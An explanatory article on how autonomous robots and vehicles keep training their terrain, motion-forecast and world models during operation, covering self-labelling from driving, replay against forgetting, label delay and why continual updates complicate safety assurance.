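# Online semi-supervised learning of environment models in autonomous systems, and how such learning can be assured

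## What is an environment model, and why keep training it during operation?

An environment model is a learned function that predicts a property or the future of an autonomous system's surroundings, which the system uses to choose its actions. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and planetary rovers all plan with such models. Engineers usually train the model on recorded data, test it and then freeze it, so that its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed during operation. Online learning instead keeps updating the parameters as the system operates and new data arrive. Most of these data have no human label, so updating a model in the field relies largely on semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

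### What the models predict

A robot in open country needs to estimate *traversability*, which is how safely or easily it can cross a piece of ground. Traversability depends on the robot as much as on the ground. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) trained terrain models for the wheeled Husky robot and the four-legged Spot. In a forest, the Husky rolled over low branches with little effort, while Spot's legs got stuck. Using the learned estimates, the Husky's planner took a shortcut through the trees, and Spot's took a gravel path around them.

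Their system, COTRATE, gives each part of a camera image a score between 0 (hard going) and 1 (easy), projects the scores onto a map and passes the map to a standard route-search algorithm, A*. A step of length $d$ over ground with score $T$ costs

$$d \times \bigl(1 + (1 - T)\,w\bigr),$$

where the engineers choose the weight $w$. Take $w = 4$. Ten metres of ground with a score of 0.5 then cost 30, and the planner prefers a 25-metre detour over perfect ground, which costs 25. If the model had put the score at 0.8, the same ten metres would cost 18 and the robot would drive straight across.

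For a car, the uncertain part of the surroundings is mostly other people. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, write the forecasting task as

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t}).$$

The model $f$ takes observations $o$ from the last $T_h$ seconds and produces a probability distribution over the states $\hat{s}$ of the next $T_f$ seconds. The output has to be a distribution because a driver nearing a junction may turn or go straight on. The planner then looks for a path for the car that fits among the predicted ones. A more accurate forecast may not improve driving much. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) compared predictors by their average displacement error, the usual accuracy metric, and found that this error was only weakly related to how well the car drove.

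A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and the system's own action. For example, it might predict where a block will lie after the system pushes it. Many recent world models are *latent*, which means they predict compressed representations of observations instead of the observations themselves. An encoder turns the camera image into a short vector $z_t$, and a predictor computes $\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, u_t)$, where $u_t$ encodes the action. Other models keep the standard equations of mechanics and learn only the effects those equations leave out. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas, 2025) starts from the standard rigid-body equations for a four-legged robot and adds a learned correction for unknown loads and uneven ground.

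### From prediction to action

The usual way to act on a world model is *model predictive control* (MPC), which repeats four steps:

1. The planner proposes a short sequence of actions, and the model predicts the state after each one.
2. The planner scores the predicted states, for instance by their distance from a goal, and searches for the sequence with the best total.
3. The machine carries out the first action, or the first few, and discards the rest.
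4. Sensors report where the machine has actually ended up, and planning starts again from there.

Terrain models fit the same scheme. In *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024), an off-road vehicle predicts a traversal cost and a speed limit for each patch of ground, and an MPC-family controller uses the resulting maps to steer.

Constant replanning makes MPC more tolerant of errors, since each new observation removes the accumulated error about where the machine is. But replanning doesn't correct the model, which will make the same mistake at the next step. Searching for high-scoring actions can make this worse, since some actions score well only because the model is wrong about them. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaJEPA* that even small one-step errors compound over the planning horizon, so a plan can succeed in the model's rollout but fail in the world.

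### Why a frozen model goes stale

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it encounters in operation. *Environment drift* is a change in the surroundings over time, whereas *model drift* is a change over time in the model's own parameters, which can happen only if the model keeps learning. In *Towards Long-term Autonomy*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2022) sort the changes a robot encounters by pace and regularity: pedestrians move quickly and furniture slowly, day and night alternate regularly, and people's clothing varies at random. They conclude that no static model can fully adapt to all of these changes.

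The clearest numbers come from moving a model to a new place. *COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested QCNet, a path predictor trained on driving data from the United States, on vehicles in two South Korean cities. Without further training, its average displacement error, counting only the best of its several guesses, was 0.767. After part of the network was trained further on Korean data, the error was 0.182. Some of that gap may be due to the shorter history in the Korean data, which covered two seconds for each scene compared with five in the American data, rather than to differences in driving. The American training was still useful, since a copy trained from scratch on the Korean data missed the vehicles' final positions by more than the unadapted American model did (2.720 against 1.460).

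Weather and season change a robot's surroundings even when it stays in one place. Training data often under-represent bad weather; Yan and colleagues cite a count in which only one of the 328,000 images in COCO, a standard dataset, shows fog. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared fixed reference vectors for terrain with vectors that the vehicle recomputed as it drove, and the recomputed vectors transferred much better between seasons.

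The machine changes too. *Physics-Aware Sparse Learning and Selective Online Adaptation for Euler-Lagrange Robot Dynamics* (2026) lists payload, friction and aerodynamic effects among the causes of error in a robot's standard equations of motion. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a quadruped subjected to unknown forces followed a set path up to 67% more accurately with a self-correcting controller than with the same type of controller using a fixed model. The self-correcting controller also did much better under changing floor friction and loads of up to 8 kg. Direct evidence on slow wear is harder to find. The closest experiments are in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026), which scaled a robot's actuators to 0.76 of normal and examined how it recovered.

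One could instead train the model on a much wider range of conditions and then freeze it, and sometimes a frozen model handles changed conditions anyway. In one of the AdaJEPA tests, a maze in which the experimenters changed the agent's mass and damping, the frozen model already did well, perhaps because it received the last three frames as input and could infer the new dynamics from them. But Zhou and colleagues note that controllers trained to tolerate a wide range of conditions tend to be overcautious, and in the actuator work, the controllers trained on varied dynamics recovered more slowly than the one that corrected itself online. Updating a model during operation dates back to at least 1979, when an industrial controller called self-adapting IDCOM re-estimated a small process model while running and used the result to retune itself.

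### A robot with five minutes of labels

Suppose a landowner buys a wheeled robot to inspect fences on a wooded estate. The robot uses a single camera to predict how hard the ground is to cross. On a dry summer day, an operator drives it around for five minutes and grades the ground it crosses. After that it works alone for months, through fallen leaves, mud and frost, sometimes with a heavy toolbox on its back. This example is invented, but real systems start with as little training. In *Wild Visual Navigation* (2024), by Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, a robot learned on board to tell passable from impassable ground in under five minutes, from a short human demonstration.

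If the camera takes ten images a second, the five minutes yield 3,000 labelled images. Three months of eight-hour days yield about 26 million more, with nobody there to label them. Even for a research project, Hindel and colleagues hand-labelled only 2,450 test images from a collection of about 50,000. Labels that do arrive may arrive late. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) covers both missing labels and "verification latency", the wait before a label arrives.

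Machine learning has four standard terms for how it uses such data. *Supervised* learning fits a function to inputs paired with correct outputs. *Unsupervised* learning has only inputs and looks for structure in them, such as clusters of similar images. *Self-supervised* learning also needs no external labels, but it builds a training target from the inputs, as *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) defines it. A common exercise is to hide part of an image and predict it from the rest. *Semi-supervised* learning uses labelled and unlabelled examples together.

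The terms supervised, self-supervised and semi-supervised overlap in this field. Learning to predict where a car will be in four seconds is supervised in form, since each input has a correct output, but that output comes from observing where the car went, not from a human label. Sivaprakasam and colleagues call SALON self-supervised, and the same term appears in COTRATE's title, but both are semi-supervised in the plain sense of the word because people provide some of the supervision. With SALON, a person first clicks on a tree to mark it as something to avoid, and the team had earlier tuned the system's measure of roughness to match a passenger's scores. With COTRATE, someone has to pick five minutes of smooth ground as the standard of comparison.

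### Where the training signal comes from

It is more informative to ask whether the target for a given update came from a person, the world or the model itself.

A *human label* is a target that a person provides, such as the operator's grades on the first day. It can supply knowledge that the robot could not safely gather, for instance that a pond is impassable. But human labels do not always produce the better model. *FLINT* (2026) compared terrain models that differed only in the source of their labels, in an outdoor trial with a Husky on one route. The best models trained on the robot's own driving needed fewer human interventions than a model trained on human labels for the same task.

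An *outcome label* is a target that comes from what the system later observes. The estate robot predicts that a patch will be smooth, then drives over it and measures the shaking. A car predicts a cyclist's path and sees a few seconds later where the cyclist went. For world models, *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) describes the observed next state as a free signal that does not depend on how the planner chose the action. That is true of each label, but the robot's actions still determine which labels it collects. Sivaprakasam and colleagues point out that a robot can learn from its own ride only about ground it can physically drive on, which is why they added the click on the tree.

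A *pseudo-label* is a model's own prediction used as if it were a true label. The estate robot has never crossed the far meadow, but its model scores the meadow at 0.9, and the update treats that score as correct. The model can produce pseudo-labels immediately for any place, but they contain no new observation of that place. The standard method, self-training, therefore keeps only predictions above a confidence threshold. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) explains that this threshold is hard to set because a high one leaves few examples to learn from, while a low one admits wrong labels that reinforce the model's existing biases. In the worst case, the model collapses and gives nearly the same output for every input.

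Real pipelines mix the sources, sometimes within one image. COTRATE scores the strip of ground that the robot has crossed, then averages the scores over the surrounding region that looks similar. Only the strip's scores reflect the outcome of a crossing, so the scores for the rest of the region depend on the assumption that ground that looks alike feels alike.

### How often the model changes

Updates also differ in when they happen, and hence in how much anyone can check beforehand.

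The fastest updates happen on board, within seconds, while the machine is using the model. AdaJEPA repeatedly plans, executes, makes one small parameter change and replans. This is a form of *test-time adaptation*, updating a trained model on the unlabelled data it meets in use. AdaJEPA starts every episode from the same pretrained model, and *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) likewise restores the original parameters after each task. COTRATE instead carries its changes forward from terrain to terrain, so an early mistake can persist on later terrains. Yan and colleagues warn that online learning is especially sensitive to whether its first examples are correct.

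A slower alternative is to update the model between missions. The estate robot returns to its shed at night, trains on the day's recordings and sets out in the morning with new parameters. This leaves hours for a program to run the new model on a fixed set of test images, or for a person to check the scores and, if necessary, keep yesterday's version. However, the robot then works a whole day with a model that may already be out of date.

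With central retraining, the manufacturer gathers data from many machines, trains one new model, tests it and releases it to the whole fleet. Each released version is frozen, so the process resembles ordinary software development, and an update can take weeks. Park and colleagues' Korean adaptation used this approach, with about 494,000 recorded trajectories and 150 passes over the data on a data-centre processor. Central retraining can be combined with faster adaptation on board. In their motion-prediction survey, Wang and colleagues propose a cycle in which a vehicle adapts on board to unfamiliar situations and also stores them, so that people can annotate them for the next central training run.

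### The assurance problem

Suppose the landowner has the robot tested for a day and it passes. The result holds for the parameters the robot had that day, but if it learns on board, a week later it is driving with parameters that nobody has tested. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For this robot, it would have to cover every model that the updating might produce, including those learned from bad data. The data also depend on the model, because its errors affect both what the robot does and what it trains on next. If an update makes the model score wet leaves too low, the robot drives round them and never records the smooth ride that would have corrected the score.

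## How does a robot turn its own driving into training labels?

When a robot drives over a patch of ground, its sensors record how the crossing went. Its camera has usually photographed the same patch a few seconds earlier, so software can make a training example by labeling the photo with the sensor record. A model trained on enough of these examples can score ground that the robot has only seen from a distance.

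Robots have been generating training labels from their own driving since the 2000s. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from LAGR, a research programme on off-road learning, that took the areas a robot had visited as examples of good ground and used a bumper to collect examples of bad ground. *Online Learning Techniques for Improving Robot Navigation in Unfamiliar Domains* (Sofman, 2010) used reliable traversal-cost estimates for nearby ground to train a model of distant ground during the drive. This cut driving time by 34% on one set of test courses, and the module later ran for more than 740 km in field tests for DARPA, the US defence research agency. *BADGR* (2020) learned from a robot's own record to predict collisions and bumps. Frey and colleagues then built Wild Visual Navigation on a large pretrained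 vision network, so only a small network had to be trained in the field.

### From wheel slip to a score

A robot's body offers several signals about the ground. A motion sensor measures vibration, motor currents reflect effort, and the gap between commanded and actual speed reveals slip. Wild Visual Navigation uses only the speed gap. If the robot receives the command $(\bar v_x, \bar v_y)$ and moves at $(v_x, v_y)$, then

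$$v_{\text{error}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl((\bar v_x - v_x)^2 + (\bar v_y - v_y)^2\bigr), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(v_{\text{error}} - v_{\text{thr}})}}.$$

The score $\tau$ runs from 0 (impassable) to 1 (easy). Engineers choose the steepness $k$ and the midpoint $v_{\text{thr}}$ for each robot. With $k = 20$ and $v_{\text{thr}} = 0.1$, a robot commanded to drive straight ahead at one metre per second gives the ground a score of 0.87 if it reaches 0.9 metres per second, and 0.17 if it reaches only 0.4.

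In *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026), the robot takes five measurements at every footfall: how far the foot slides, the average load on it, the ratio of sideways to vertical force, the energy used to move, and how sharply the load rises at touchdown. The model predicts each one separately, because a single number would not show the reason for a low score. An operator who cares more about slipping than about energy can change how much each measurement counts without retraining the model.

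The software then finds the same ground in a camera image. By the time the robot stands on a patch, its front camera points past it, so the software keeps recent images along with the robot's position at each one. It projects the track of the wheels or feet back into those images, using the camera's calibration and the robot's estimate of its own motion. Bricarello and colleagues accept only images that were taken before the foot landed, are at most five seconds old, and show the same 5 cm cell of ground. This keeps the training input comparable to what the model will have when it predicts.

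The projected track is a narrow strip, so Wild Visual Navigation and COTRATE spread its average score over the similar-looking region around it. A small network then learns to predict the score from the features, and the robot runs that network on every new image.

This can work within minutes. In a park in Oxford, Mattamala and colleagues found that the model's predictions were very poor after 21 seconds of training, but after two minutes it could tell passable dirt from a tree. In a wood, after a two-minute demonstration, the robot reached all eight of its goals, which the operator had deliberately placed behind trees. The team also sent it along a park footpath for three runs totalling about 2.5 km, but they switched learning off after the demonstration, so they were testing a briefly trained, frozen model. On the one run with less cautious settings, the robot headed for patches of mud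 that resembled the path, and a person had to steer it back.

### A score learned from the body's sensors

A slip score misses difficult ground when the robot uses more energy to keep to its commanded speed. COTRATE, a system by Hindel and colleagues, instead learns its score from all the robot's body sensors together.

It does this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code. For Spot, the input is one second of readings from 129 channels, including joints, feet and motors. Husky has only 33 channels, some of them slow, so its input covers ten seconds. The code has 16 numbers. Training pulls together the codes of moments less than 1.6 seconds apart, since the ground has probably not changed in between. It also keeps the codes from all becoming the same.

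A person then drives the robot for five minutes over smooth ground, which was asphalt in the experiments. Let $\overline{P_A}$ be the average code from that drive and $P_t$ the code at some later time $t$. The traversability score is the cosine similarity of the two:

$$T_{S,t} = \frac{\langle \overline{P_A}, P_t \rangle}{\lVert \overline{P_A} \rVert \, \lVert P_t \rVert}.$$

If the codes had two numbers instead of 16, asphalt might be $(1, 0)$ and gravel $(0.8, 0.6)$, so gravel would score 0.8. Sand at $(0.3, 0.95)$ would score about 0.3.

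The formula measures how closely a terrain resembles asphalt. This is a good measure of difficulty only if the autoencoder happens to arrange the terrains by difficulty. On Spot it mostly did, and the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with energy efficiency. On Husky the correlation was 0.64, partly because coarse gravel shook the robot so hard that vibration dominated the autoencoder's code. The correlation also depends heavily on the sensors, and on Spot it fell to 0.17 without the foot readings.

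In operation, the five minutes of smooth ground are the only human input. Development needed more, because someone had to identify the terrains used for tuning. Hindel and colleagues tuned the system's settings on Husky with a search that rewarded both clear separation between these known terrains and agreement with measured effort.

The visual half of COTRATE starts from DINOv3, a pretrained vision network that stays frozen. Pixels join the driven strip if their features have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the strip. A small trainable network then turns the DINOv3 features into new features $F_t$, and training minimises the alignment loss

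$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\langle \overline{F_A}, F_t \rangle}{\lVert \overline{F_A} \rVert \, \lVert F_t \rVert} - T_{V,t}\right)^2,$$

where $\overline{F_A}$ is the average feature of the asphalt images and $T_{V,t}$ is the score after spreading. If gravel scored 0.8 against asphalt on the body sensors, the loss pushes pictures of gravel towards a similarity of 0.8 with pictures of asphalt. In Hindel and colleagues' comparison, a larger network trained to output the score directly chose paths that took 88% more effort.

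### Keeping what the robot learned last month

Updating a network on new terrain can erase what it learned about earlier terrain, because the new examples change the same parameters that held the earlier knowledge. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. For example, the estate robot might no longer recognise gravel in spring if it spent November learning from wet leaves.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from the past into each update. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) points out that the store eventually takes too much memory if it grows with every new environment, but may lose valuable examples if its size is fixed. The paper's system trains a second network to generate plausible terrain features from earlier environments, so it doesn't need to store past data. The old model labels these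 features, and the system favours the samples with low uncertainty.

COTRATE stores 200 visual features. It chooses them by repeatedly picking the feature furthest from those already chosen, which keeps rare terrain represented even after the robot has spent weeks on grass. It also saves the model's current output for each stored feature and penalizes later updates that change it. Because the penalty applies whether or not the saved output was correct, replay also preserves the model's errors.

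Hindel and colleagues tested this by presenting the terrains one after another and measuring how well the predicted terrain regions overlapped with hand-drawn ones, with 100% being a perfect match. The overlap averaged 8% without replay and 32.5% with it. Also pasting stored features into unlabelled parts of the image raised it to 33.2%. Increasing storage to 2,000 features didn't help, giving 31.0%, while storing only 20 gave 28.3%. Replaying at every tenth step instead of every step roughly halved the overlap, to 16.0%. A model trained on all the terrains together reached 41.6%, so replay didn't prevent all of the loss.

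Bricarello and colleagues add a test to replay. A newly trained model replaces the old one only if it does better on recent footfalls and at most slightly worse on a fixed set of old ones. In a recorded sequence of artificial grass, textured foam and foam, the fit on the old set worsened by 0.61%, compared with 0.79% for replay alone. This is a 23% relative reduction, but a small absolute one, and the old set was also used to decide which models to accept. On a separate test of the original laboratory floor, the error grew by 0.80% instead of 0.92%.

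### How well COTRATE chose paths

Hindel and colleagues collected their roughly 50,000 images over four months, using two robots on 11 kinds of terrain. They tested path planning at three distant sites, with 50 trials per experiment from slightly different starting points. They calculated effort, their main measure, by multiplying the distance travelled on each terrain by the typical motor current on that terrain.

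COTRATE had lower average effort than every competing method on both robots at all three sites, but the size of its advantage varied. At the first site, Spot's average effort was 7.02 with COTRATE, 7.12 with the best competitor and 10.02 on the shortest route. The difference between COTRATE and the best competitor was well within the spread of the trials. At the second site, the figures were 3.28 for COTRATE and 3.87 for the best competitor.

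The team also trained COTRATE's visual model on simpler scores. At Spot's second site, effort rose to 6.18 with a slip score, 6.53 with vibration and 7.98 with raw motor torque, which is noisy over short periods. This is good evidence that the learned score saves energy, but not that it is better for every purpose. For a robot carrying something fragile, vibration would matter more than motor current.

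The system failed to recognise some terrain. On Spot, it recognised less than 1% of the bare dirt at the test sites. It had been trained on dirt from a pathway, but the test dirt was in a playground and looked like sand.

A model trained on one robot can be useful on another. With Spot's model and no further training, Husky recognised terrain better than with its own (21.8% overlap against 17.7%) and planned about equally well at two of the three sites. Transfer in the other direction was worse, and Spot's effort at the first site rose from 7.02 to 8.42 with Husky's model. Hindel and colleagues expect such transfer to work only between robots that move easily over the same ground.

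### How far should a label spread?

Spreading a label beyond the track assumes that ground which looks like the track also drives like it. *FLINT* tested how much the spreading contributes, by turning the same driven tracks into labels in three ways:

- The *track-only* method labels the strip that the wheels will cover in the next two seconds as passable, and samples negative examples from outside a margin around it.
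- The *object* method divides the image into regions such as "grass" or "dirt trail" with a segmentation network, SAM3, and labels a whole region passable if at least 5% of it overlaps the strip.
- The *cluster* method groups patches by the similarity of their features and labels each group by its overlap with the strip.

Each set of labels was used to train an identical small network on top of the same frozen DINOv3. A fourth network learned from 2,952 images labelled by people. All four then steered a Husky along one route on one day with the same planner, for 4.47 km in total, and an operator took over when necessary. The last column gives each network's accuracy at ranking passable ground above impassable ground in a separate set of human-labelled images. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

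| Labels | Distance (m) | Interventions | Autonomy | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1,126 | 3 | 99.0% | 0.956 |
| Cluster | 1,060 | 3 | 97.7% | 0.948 |
| Human | 1,115 | 7 | 96.3% | 0.985 |
| Track-only | 1,165 | 8 | 87.5% | 0.639 |

The best-supported result is that track-only labels work poorly, which showed both in the field and on the separate images. The evidence for outperforming human labels is weaker. Each method had only one run, so a difference between three and seven interventions could easily be chance, and some interventions corrected the planner at a sharp turn when the terrain scores were fine. The human-trained network also did best on the separate images, though people had labelled those too.

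The FLINT experiment trained all four networks beforehand and kept them fixed on the Husky, so none of them learned during operation. The driven tracks used to make the other three sets of labels came from TartanDrive, a collection of drives by an all-terrain vehicle. The experiment therefore tests the quality of the labels, but not whether a robot can safely keep learning from such labels as it drives.

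FLINT also tested one online learner, a version of Wild Visual Navigation, and it did badly. For 24 recorded Husky drives, the test compared the predicted cost of the driven path with the predicted costs of 100 random alternatives. A score of 0 means the driven path had the lowest predicted cost, and random guessing would score 50. FLINT's three networks averaged between 18 and 27, while Wild Visual Navigation averaged 54.

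That result deserves some caution because the original software didn't fit the team's robot, so they wrote their own version. They ran it on replayed logs, where it learned from speed errors but never steered the robot. A slip score may also provide little training signal on a wheeled robot that holds its speed on most ground. Hindel and colleagues used the published code on Spot and got mixed results. At their first site, the method's paths were barely better than the shortest route (9.57 against 10.02), but at the second it was COTRATE's closest competitor.

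### Ground the robot has not driven on

A drive produces many examples of passable ground but almost none of impassable ground, because operators keep robots away from hazards such as ponds. Ground beside the track may also be passable, like most of the lawn next to the robot's path. If a model is trained with everything beside the track labeled impassable, it will steer the robot away from good ground, and the robot will never make the crossings that would correct the mistake.

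FLINT's object method does better by leaving regions that the track barely touches unlabeled, so they have no influence on training. The exception is sky, which always counts as negative. Bricarello and colleagues apply similar caution to the finished map, where cells the robot has not observed stay unknown instead of counting as safe.

Wild Visual Navigation takes a middle course. It gives undriven segments a target of zero but adjusts how much each one counts:

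$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trav}} = \sum_{\text{driven}} \bigl(f(x_n) - \tau_n\bigr)^2 + \sum_{\text{undriven}} (1 - c_n)\, f(x_n)^2.$$

Here $f(x_n)$ is the predicted score of segment $n$, and $c_n$ is close to 1 if the segment looks like ground the robot has driven on. Familiar grass that the robot hasn't driven on therefore has almost no effect. An unfamiliar pond counts fully as impassable, and so does the first snow of the winter, even if the robot could easily cross the snow.

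If the labeller abstains everywhere, though, the model never sees a clear example of bad ground. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SyNeT*, argue that the model then predicts blurred boundaries and has trouble recognising rare obstacles. They use an image generator to paint obstacles such as rocks, logs and boxes into a fifth of the training photographs, and label those pixels impassable. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* takes its negative examples from obstacles that a laser scanner has detected with high confidence, and leaves the remaining ground unlabelled. Both methods suit solid objects better than a bog, which has no distinctive shape to detect and would appear in the painted photographs only if somebody thought to include it. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) train a system to learn speed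 limits from recorded expert drives. They also give a small number of undriven cells a target speed of zero, accepting some false negatives for the sake of caution.

### Labels from another body

Traversability depends on the robot as well as the terrain, as the survey *Tele-Traversability* (2026) also notes, so a label made by driving reflects both. But the label is usually stored with only an image of the terrain. FLINT gives the example of a robot heavy enough to crush a bush. Its drives label bushes as passable, and a smaller robot that reuses those labels will get stuck. FLINT's own field test relied on such a transfer, from an all-terrain vehicle to a Husky, and the paper doesn't measure how the change of vehicle affected performance.

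Pooling data from several robots exposes the problem, because their labels contradict each other. A four-legged robot's drives mark stairs as passable, while a wheeled robot's do not. *Towards Capability-Aware Traversability Navigation for Unstructured Environments* (Capezzuto, Tommaselli et al., 2026) deals with this by giving the model a second input, a list of how well the robot copes with each of ten terrain types. The model then produces a different map for each robot from the same photograph. A vision-language model writes the list from a description of the robot, so it is only a rough guide, and most of the training signal comes from the recorded drives.

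COTRATE can instead correct the labels by further training. Hindel and colleagues first trained models for Spot and Husky separately in a forest. When they continued training each robot's model on the other's forest data, the route preferences switched. Replay, which holds the model to its old outputs, didn't prevent this because COTRATE periodically regenerates those stored outputs, and they gradually moved towards the new preference.

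Labels from a single robot can also conflict. Lee and colleagues include the robot's speed among the inputs, so a slope that gives good grip at walking pace can get a lower score at full speed. Their model does not take payload or tyre wear as inputs. If the estate robot learned its scores unladen in summer and now carries a toolbox, replay will keep training it on stored examples from when it was lighter.

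## How does a model correct itself from what happens next?

A robot has to drive over a patch of ground before it can label the patch. A forecast of another road user's path is easier to label, because the car only has to wait and see where the road user goes.

### Forecasting other road users

*T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) trains path predictors on one driving dataset and continues training them while they run on another. The car's sensors have already recorded how each road user moved over the last three seconds. T4P goes back to the start of that interval, gives the network the tracks and lane map as they stood then, and trains it to predict the recorded paths. The updated network then forecasts the next three seconds.

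The network proposes six paths for each of the $N$ road users, and the loss counts only the closest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{k}\, \lVert Y^{n} - \hat{Y}^{n,k} \rVert^2 .$$

Here $Y^n$ is the path that road user $n$ took and $\hat{Y}^{n,k}$ is the network's $k$-th prediction of that path. If a driver turns left, the network is not penalized for also predicting that the driver would go straight.

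Earlier methods mostly changed only the last layer, because a few late labels can damage what the deeper layers learned in training. T4P changes every layer and adds a second training task, reconstructing hidden pieces of tracks and lane lines. When Park and colleagues moved a model from the nuScenes dataset to the Lyft dataset, its average displacement error was 1.108 without adaptation. Training only the decoder, the part that outputs the paths, reduced the error to 0.864. Training every layer reduced it to only 0.942 when the model learned from outcomes alone, but to 0.776 when it trained on both tasks.

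T4P also gives each tracked road user its own small vector, which starts as the average for its class (such as "pedestrian") and then adjusts to how that individual moves. In one test, these vectors cut the error from 0.581 to 0.391.

T4P reduced the error of three-second forecasts from 0.956 to 0.421, averaged over three changes of dataset. The reduction for six-second forecasts was smaller, from 0.965 to 0.774. These tests used recorded drives, so the forecasts had no effect on how a car drove. The datasets also supplied the tracks, whereas a real car relies on a tracker that sometimes confuses two pedestrians who cross paths. The outcome label then pairs one person's past path with the other's future path.

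In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) forecast the second half of an already observed track from the first half, so they don't have to wait for new observations. However, they use the result as an alarm and leave the predictor unchanged. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends adaptation from forecasting to systems that plan directly from sensor data.

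### Label delay

A forecast covering $H$ time steps has no complete label until $H$ steps later. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 83 metres before the label for a six-second forecast is complete. The scenes that T4P used for six-second forecasts averaged about 16 seconds, so the first complete label came more than a third of the way through an average scene.

Training on a shorter stretch of the path reduces the wait but can make forecasts less accurate. Park and colleagues also tested MEK, an older method that updates only the last layer. Its error on three-second forecasts was 0.691 when updates came after the full three seconds and 0.913 when they came after half that time.

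Some published evaluations ignore the delay and give the model the whole target one step after the forecast, before most of it has happened. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini found in *Training on the Future* (2026) that this can inflate the apparent gains of simple methods by up to 110%. They enforced the real delay in the code of four published adaptation methods and ran them on five standard datasets, including weather and electricity records. On one dataset, all four methods beat the frozen model. On the other four, the largest statistically significant improvement was half a percent, and on each, at least one method did significantly worse than the frozen model. On a dataset with heavy drift, when the delay was longer than the minimum, every method with a measurable effect was harmful, probably because the corrections arrived after conditions had changed again.

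None of these datasets contained the paths of individual road users. T4P also waits for the full label, so this kind of leak does not explain its gains. But its tests did not include the extra time a real car would need for tracking and processing.

### The AdaJEPA loop

A world model that predicts one step ahead gets its label almost at once. AdaJEPA, by Wang and colleagues, uses that label to update a latent world model between one plan and the next. The model predicts the next encoded image, $\hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, u_t)$, from the current encoded image $z_t$ and the encoded action $u_t$. The user specifies the task with a picture of the desired result, which the encoder turns into $z_g$. The planner then searches for the actions that minimise

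$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \alpha_k \, \lVert \hat{z}_{t+k} - z_g \rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead and the weights $\alpha_k$ set how much each step counts. After the machine has carried out the first action, or a short block of actions, the encoder turns the new camera picture into $z_{t+1}$, which is the label. AdaJEPA keeps recent transitions in a buffer $B$ and reduces the loss

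$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \ell\bigl(f(z_i, u_i),\ \mathrm{sg}(z_{i+1})\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ measures the distance between two vectors. Then it plans again with the updated model.

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means *stop-gradient*: the update treats the target as a fixed number. Without it, training could reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. In the extreme case, the encoder would collapse, leaving a useless model with zero error. Wang and colleagues found that removing the stop-gradient made little difference when they updated only the last layers, by one step, so such a small update may already limit collapse.

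An example with one parameter shows what an update does. A block sits at 0 and the goal is at 3. The model assumes that a push of size $u$ moves the block by $g\,u$, with $g = 1$, but the table is sticky and the true factor is 0.6. The machine tries a push of 1, predicts a movement of 1 and observes 0.6. The squared error is $(g - 0.6)^2$, with a slope of 0.8 at $g = 1$, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.25 lowers $g$ to 0.8. The remaining distance is 2.4. With the updated model, the machine chooses a push of 3 and the block reaches 2.4, which is short of the goal but closer than the 2.04 it would have reached with the old model's push of 2.4.

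By default, AdaJEPA takes one gradient step per replan, changes only the last layers of the encoder and predictor, and trains on the five most recent transitions. In timing tests, this added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each replan.

### Which changes it could correct

Wang and colleagues tested AdaJEPA in two simulated settings. In one, a round pusher moves a block to a target position, and in the other, an agent finds its way through a maze.

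Adaptation gave some of its largest gains in the tests of block shape. It nearly doubled the success rate on shapes absent from training and added more than 20 percentage points even on familiar ones. It also clearly improved results under blur, noise and dim light. Gains were small when the agent's mass or damping changed, since the frozen model already performed well. In unfamiliar mazes, success rose from 49.3% to 55.3% with the default settings and to 70.7% when AdaJEPA updated the predictor's first layer instead of its last. The best layer to update therefore depends on the kind of change, which a robot may not know beforehand.

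Gains were only modest when the experimenters recoloured either the block or the fixed outline that serves as a visual reference, painting it red. The model had probably used colour to tell the two apart. Outcome labels do little to correct this problem, because the label $z_{i+1}$ comes from the same encoder as the prediction. If the encoder confuses the block with the outline, the label contains the same error.

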